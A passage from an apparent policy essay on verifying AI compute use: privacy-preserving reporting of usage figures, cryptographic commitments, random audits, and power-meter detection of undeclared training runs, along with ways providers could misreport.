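Rescaled compute figures would have the same weakness. If an authority published the six customers' use as fractions of the largest, B would recognise its own figure, 0.79. It could then divide its 9.5 units by 0.79 to get A's 12 units, and convert the other four figures the same way.

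### Adding noise to a total

The suppression rules are designed for competitors that know little beyond their own figures, whereas differential privacy also protects a company's figure from a competitor that knows all the others.

If an authority that has the exact figures adds noise of scale 1 to their total, a total of 30 units would be published as a figure between 27 and 33 about 95% of the time. If the authority added the same noise to the 21.5 units for customers above 8, B could usually calculate A's use by subtraction only to within 3 units. The noise gives A some protection but hides very little about the provider's own total. Reiss and colleagues raised this objection in 2012, noting that differential privacy is designed to preserve the aggregates that companies may want to hide.

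With noise of scale 20, which hides a customer's whole use up to the cap of 20 units, one published total in 20 would be off by more than 60 units, twice the true figure. More customers would help, because the noise stays the same while the total grows. With n customers, the total is at most n times the cap, and the noise has a scale of the cap divided by epsilon. The margin that contains 95% of the errors is three times that scale, so as a share of the total it is at least

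3 ÷ (n × ε)

| Customers | Smallest possible margin at epsilon 1 | At epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

These margins are for the best case, in which every customer uses the full cap. The six customers in the example use a quarter of the cap on average, so their margin at epsilon 1 is four times as large, or 200%. A cap high enough for a 100-unit run would raise it to 1,000%.

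The acceptable error depends on the question. If total use doubled from 30 to 60 units in six months, noise of scale 1 would barely affect the comparison. With noise of scale 20, the difference between the two reports would have a standard deviation of 40 units, more than the 30-unit growth. When the total covers only a handful of firms, it can therefore show growth if the noise is just large enough to hide small changes, but not if it is large enough to hide a firm's entire use.

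Counts are much easier to protect than amounts. One customer can change the number of customers above the threshold by at most 1, however much compute it uses, so noise of scale 1 hides its whole contribution. If 12 customers were above the threshold, the published count would be between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time. If only A were above it, the same noise would make the count nearly useless.

### Systems that reveal only totals

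Some systems let a recipient learn a total without seeing the individual figures. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google uses to study how people use its AI features. Phones and other devices encrypt their data before uploading it. Google's servers can decrypt it only inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that keep their memory encrypted and can prove which program they are running. The program adds up the data and applies differential privacy, and Google sees only the noisy results. In one case, a language model sorted transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and Google received the overall distribution of topics.

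Unlike adding ordinary noise or reporting coarse ranges, this approach needs special hardware. It also depends on the hardware maker not colluding with Google, and it doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels such as the timing of the computation.

The system's privacy unit is currently a single upload, which gives little protection to compute use that continues from month to month. A compute regulator that copied the system would need to change the unit. Google plans to support other units, such as one user's data for a week.

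The cap on each contribution would be a bigger problem. The system can set it automatically near the 83rd percentile, so that a few very large contributions don't require adding more noise. For the six customers, the cap would be about 9.5 units, the amount B used. A's 12 units would count as 9.5, and the total before noise would fall from 30 to 27.5. If A had used 100 units, the total would still be 27.5, although the true total would be 118. A cap like this does little harm in a survey of millions of phones, where no single user changes the total much, but a few developers may account for most AI compute.

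Google also plans to offer a minimum-count rule, but Cheu and colleagues warn that fake contributors can defeat it. If A were the only customer in a region, a rival could open two small accounts there to bring the count to three, then subtract its own use from the published total to find A's. Differential privacy would still protect A, because it limits what the rival can learn however many of the other contributors are fake.

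McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, use encryption without noise. Their system would tell chip designers how people use graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. Software on each GPU samples measurements from the chip's performance counters, sorts them into 128 intervals and encrypts the count for each. A separate server combines the counts from many users without being able to read them, because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

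Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

The chip designer has the decryption key but receives only the combined counts, and an anonymity network hides who sent them. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, one server costing about $6,000 a year could handle the work.

McDougall and colleagues considered differential privacy but rejected it, because in their experiments the noise spoiled the detailed distributions they wanted to measure. Each interval needs its own noise, which can hide a small count even when the overall total stays accurate. The seven coarse ranges from earlier, which contain 0, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0 customers, show the effect with much smaller numbers. Noise of scale 1 would shift about half of these counts by more than 0.7, and a reader could hardly tell an empty range from one with a customer in it.

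Compute providers could use the same encryption to give a regulator an exact total of 30 units without showing it any customer's figure. But encryption protects only the numbers that go into the total, so if the regulator published a total for A and B alone, B could still subtract its own use to find A's. The protection also fails if the server and the regulator share what they have with each other. Leaving out noise is easier to justify for a total across 100,000 GPUs than for one across six customers, where one contributor can be 40% of the sum.

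### Comparing reported use with installed capacity

A regulator that sees only totals can still check for unreported compute. Suppose a provider's installed chips could have delivered 40 units in the quarter and it reports 30. The unexplained 10 units equal the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so an unreported run of that size is possible. If the gap were only 4 units, such a run would be impossible, provided the regulator had counted all the chips and estimated their output correctly.

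The capacity figure is uncertain because it depends on utilization. About 129,000 H100s deliver 40 units at 40% utilization, but they would deliver only 30 at 30%, which would eliminate the gap, and 50 at 50%, which would double it to 20. Comparing chip-hours avoids this problem because it doesn't require assuming a utilization rate. The provider had about 278 million chip-hours available and would have billed 208 million of them if customers used the chips at 40%. The regulator would then have to find out whether the other 70 million were idle, lost to repairs, used by the provider itself or used by an unreported customer.

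The comparison works best for a single site or a small provider. For a provider that could deliver 1,000 units a quarter, a 1% error would already equal the 10-unit threshold, so a national total is far too coarse. Noise adds to the error. With noise of scale 1, the 10-unit gap would usually appear as something between 7 and 13, but with noise of scale 20 it could appear as anything from −50 to 70.

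Even an exact comparison finds only compute that the provider left out. It would not detect A's run if the provider included it in the 30 reported units but described it as ordinary cloud work. It would also miss a run split between two providers if both reported their totals honestly.

The EU's database contains some of the data needed for such a check. For each data center, operators report the installed power of the computing equipment and the energy it used. A site with 100 megawatts installed could use at most 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, so if it used 700, its equipment ran at an average of 80% of its rated power. If the operator had billed customers for only half of its chip-hours, the authorities would have reason to ask about the rest. However, idle chips also draw some power, and energy use cannot be used to distinguish AI training from other computing. Operators also have until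 15 May to report on the previous calendar year, so the figures for a run that began in January could arrive more than 16 months later.

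## Checking coarse or noisy reports and following them up

Comparing a provider's total with its installed capacity cannot show whether the provider put each customer in the right range or whether the noise it added was random. Coarse ranges and noise limit what readers can learn from a true figure, but they don't ensure that the figure is true, and they make a false one harder to notice.

Suppose A's provider records 6 units instead of 12, while the regulator estimates 12 units, give or take 20%, from what it knows of A's chip rentals. An exact report of 6 units would contradict that estimate. A coarse report of 3.16 to 10 units would not, because it overlaps the estimate between 9.6 and 10. A noisy report of about 6 would look odd, since it is 3.6 units below the low end of the estimate. But noise of scale 1 lowers a figure by at least that much about 1% of the time, so the provider could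 blame chance.

### Who measures, who rounds and who draws the noise

Measurement is the hardest part to check. Counters on the chips would be the most precise source, but Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even chips such as the H100 have no tamper-evident usage log. Whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Monfared and colleagues instead send the chip timed puzzles, which take longer to solve when the chip is busy with other work. They treat the solving times as rough indicators of use, not proof.

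A bill is better evidence because the customer would object to paying for chip-hours it never used, and the provider would lose money by leaving any out. A developer that trains in its own data centers has no such check, since it measures its own use and bills nobody.

Rounding is easy to check afterwards. Anyone who sees B's exact figure of 9.5 units can confirm that it belongs in the range from 3.16 to 10.

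Unlike a coarse report, a noisy one can't be proved false just by finding the true figure. If A's provider reports 9 units under noise of scale 1 and an auditor later finds that the true figure was 12, this does not prove the report false, because an honest provider would report 9 or less about one time in 40. A provider can also get a low figure without inventing one, by drawing the noise 20 times and filing the lowest result. A single draw puts A below 10 units 7% of the time, but the lowest of 20 does so 75% of the time.

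An auditor could spot this from two years of exact records but couldn't prove it from a single quarter's. The eight quarterly errors would average almost 3 units below zero, whereas the average of eight errors from honest reporting has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

### Noise that an outsider can check

To keep a provider from steering the noise in its reports, the noise can be computed from both secret random bits and bits from a public source that the provider cannot influence. The provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to its secret bits, which hides them from everyone else and prevents the provider from changing them. The public bits are then released, and a fixed rule turns the two lists into the noise. The provider cannot steer the result because it chose its bits before seeing the public ones. The secret bits are needed because outsiders could otherwise calculate the noise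 and subtract it.

*Interactive Proofs for Differentially Private Counting* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) applies this idea to noisy counts. The publisher of a count supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the reader can check that the publisher drew the noise fairly without learning what the noise was. An earlier system by Narayan, Feldman and colleagues, described in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2015), proves that a published result follows correctly from a confidential database. For usage reports, an ordinary audit could replace the proof. The provider would keep the secret bits with the exact record, and an auditor who later saw both could recalculate the noise.

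These methods check only the calculation, so a provider that enters 6 units instead of the true 12 can still produce a valid proof that it added fair noise to 6.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that a few dishonest participants can distort an estimate much more when every customer randomises its own data than when everybody sends plain figures, and that stronger privacy makes the problem worse. Microsoft's one-bit counters illustrate why. With an epsilon of 1 and a maximum of 20 units, the collector has to count each 1 as 31.6 units and each 0 as −11.6 to get the right average. If A used 12 units but always sent a 0, it would lower the estimated total by 23.6 units on average, whereas in an exact total it could hide only the 12 units it used. At an epsilon of 0.1, always sending a 0 would lower the estimate by about 200 units.

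### A sealed record behind the coarse report

The regulator can check a coarse report without routinely seeing the exact figures. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level data on compute use on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. A procedure for quarterly reports based on that idea could work as follows:

1. The provider writes an exact record for each customer, with its chip-hours, the assumed utilization, the resulting FLOP and any noise drawn.
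2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the record.
3. It sends the regulator the fingerprint and the coarse range, and keeps the record.
4. The regulator may demand the record only if a trigger stated in the law occurs.
5. An auditor checks that the record matches the fingerprint, that the range follows from the record, and that the record agrees with the bills.
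6. The regulator penalises the provider if something does not match or if the provider refuses access.

Without the fingerprint, a provider that learned of an audit could write a new record to fit the range it had reported. The record also has to contain a long random string. Otherwise someone who stole the fingerprint could calculate the fingerprint for each of the 200 or so possible figures between 0 and 20 units and see which one matched.

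Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a similar arrangement for chips. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep the snapshot, while an inspector would have access only to its fingerprint but could later demand the original. Shavit notes that a refusal would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

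How confidential the exact record is depends on what triggers access to it. A law might allow access after a serious incident, or when related workloads together appear to exceed the threshold. Heim and colleagues give the example of credible evidence that somebody has trained a sophisticated model without reporting it. They compare the follow-up to a selective tax audit, and suggest that providers could ask customers to justify their activity, as banks do with suspicious transactions. G, which used 6 units at each of two providers, might answer that it trained two separate models. The providers would then check whether their records fit that explanation.

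Heim and colleagues list responses to customers that break the rules, from a fine or a reduced supply of compute to a complete loss of access. But the provider itself reports the range, and it can hardly penalize itself for reporting a false one, so the regulator would need separate powers over providers.

### Random audits

If the regulator opens records only when it suspects something, it will miss a false report that looks ordinary. It can therefore also choose some records at random, as the inspectors of chemical plants choose sites. If it audits each record with probability q, independently every quarter, its chance of catching a misreport repeated for n quarters is

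1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 10% of records audited and eight quarters of misreporting, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

| Share of records audited each quarter | Chance of catching a misreport made once | Repeated for 4 quarters | Repeated for 8 quarters | Repeated for 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 34% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 83% | 93% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 94% | 99% |

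These figures assume that an audit always recognises a false record. If it does so only four times in five, the 57% falls to 49%.

A large training run may last only one quarter, which gives the regulator only a 10% chance of catching a false report about it. The regulator can raise that chance by having each audit cover the previous seven quarters as well. Auditors then have two years to find a single misreport, and the chance that they find it is again 57%. This works only if providers have to keep their records that long.

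The coarse ranges can help the regulator decide which customers to audit. If it audits each of the six customers in the example with a 10% chance each quarter, it does 0.6 audits a quarter on average. With the same average number of audits, it could audit B and C, which are in the range just below the threshold, at 25% each and the other four at 2.5% each. Over eight quarters, it would catch a misreport repeated every quarter 90% of the time in that range, but only 18% of the time in any other range. A dishonest provider that knew these rates would report a lower range, so the regulator would need to audit the other ranges more often than this.

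The penalty needed to make misreporting unprofitable on average also depends on the chance of detection. It has to be at least 1.8 times the gain if that chance is 57%, and ten times the gain if it is 10%.

Shavit uses the same logic to sample chips instead of records. If a forbidden run used a share r of an operator's chips, and each of those chips holds an incriminating snapshot with probability w, then an inspector who examines s random chips finds at least one with a probability of about

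1 − (1 − r × w)ˢ

A large run has to use many chips, so inspectors can catch one by examining a small sample. Shavit calculates that inspectors at an operator with 100,000 H100s would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would need to examine about 770.

Monitoring the whole world would take far more work. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

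The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't show that the developer continued past it. With a threshold of 10 units, the guarantee starts at 20 and does not cover A. Shavit suggests that inspectors could halve the threshold they use, but at 5 units they would also find snapshots that counted against B and C, although neither crossed 10. The scheme also requires security features that many chips sold by 2023 lacked.

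### What physical measurement could add

Auditing a provider's records shows little if the provider has falsified them all consistently. A power meter that the regulator controls would provide evidence that doesn't depend on those records. Three studies from October and November 2026 examine what such measurements could reveal, though none measured a whole data center.

When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this cycle in a facility's power draw even when its speed drifts. They tested it on simulated five-minute recordings, some with a large training run and some in which the facility mainly ran finished models for users. When the operator didn't try to hide the training,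 the method detected at least 96% of the runs with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%.

A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean nearly three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings from a whole day into a stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for each run. Against the hardest disguise they tried, this test detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. In small experiments, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

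These rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of ordinary use themselves and have not compared it with real readings. Other loads with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. For a regulator enforcing a threshold, the more serious limit is that the rhythm does not show a run's size. If A and B trained in separate facilities, the method would probably detect both runs but could not show which had crossed 10 units.

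A sensor on a single chip picks up more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software learned only the current patterns of declared work (running a finished model or idling) and flagged anything else. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

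The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the chip was idle for about 95% of that time. It ran the model for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour while the model is running.

An alarm from this monitor signals undeclared work, whether or not that work is AI training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the alarm on almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

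The regulator would also have to witness the recording of the declared work. If the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of failure. One session is not enough, because in a rough test, a monitor using a reference recorded in about four minutes wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The study used a small model on one chip, while A's run would need around 39,000 H100s.

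To enforce a threshold, a regulator also needs to know how much computation took place. Energy looks like a natural measure, because every operation uses some:

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

But the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the number format. The same meter reading can therefore result from very different amounts of computation.

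Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as the largest amount of undeclared computation that a regulator could not rule out even with a perfect meter, divided by the machine's capacity for the declared work. If the regulator also knows the number format of the declared work, the true value of this ratio is between 0.41 and 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in lower-precision formats. The lower bound comes from an experiment in which the researchers ran that much additional work on a real chip without exceeding the energy that an honest run could have used.

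Under strict additional conditions, the bound falls to 0.059. The regulator would have to observe the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method currently allows, and rerun the declared work on its own hardware. It would also have to assume that any undeclared work resembled two workloads the researchers had measured, and that the chips' overhead stayed within a narrower range.

The measurements come from individual A100s, but they give a rough idea of the scale for a provider. A provider whose chips could deliver 40 units a quarter at 40% utilization has a peak capacity of 100 units. If the same ratios applied, a meter would be unable to rule out between 41 and 116 units of compute, or at most 5.9 units under the strict conditions. An undeclared run of 10 units could therefore be excluded only under the strict conditions.

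A power meter is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for measuring compute. If it detected training in a facility where the provider had reported none, the regulator would have good reason to open the exact record.

### The confidentiality risk of the sealed record

If each provider keeps its own exact records, the regulator has only fingerprints, which reveal nothing about use. Providers already hold these figures for billing, so the main new risk comes from keeping them for longer. If the regulator stored all the records, even sealed ones, customers could rightly object that the coarse report was meant to avoid an exact record.

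Audits also reduce honest customers' privacy. At a 10% audit rate, an honest customer has a 57% chance that an auditor opens at least one of its records over eight quarters, the same as the chance of catching a persistent misreporter. If each audit covers two years, a single audit reveals the customer's growth and possibly its training schedule.

Still, far fewer people see the exact figures than under exact reporting. If each audit covers one quarter, auditors would open about five of the six customers' 48 records in two years, whereas exact reporting would put all 48 in the regulator's files. An auditor could also read the record on the provider's premises, take no copy, and tell the regulator only whether the report was correct. Nobody needs to open the record to check the rounding, because the provider can use another zero-knowledge proof to show that the sealed figure lies between 3.16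 and 10. Somebody still has to compare the figure with the bills.

Physical checks can reveal more than an exact usage report would. A power trace could show when training starts and stops. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers recovered details of a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field. Their strictest bound requires rerunning the declared work, which would mean giving the regulator or its auditor the customer's code and data.

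A seal also protects customers only to the extent that the law restricts access. Lu expects the US Constitution to give usage logs little protection, so the statute that creates the sealed record would have to forbid access without one of the stated triggers.
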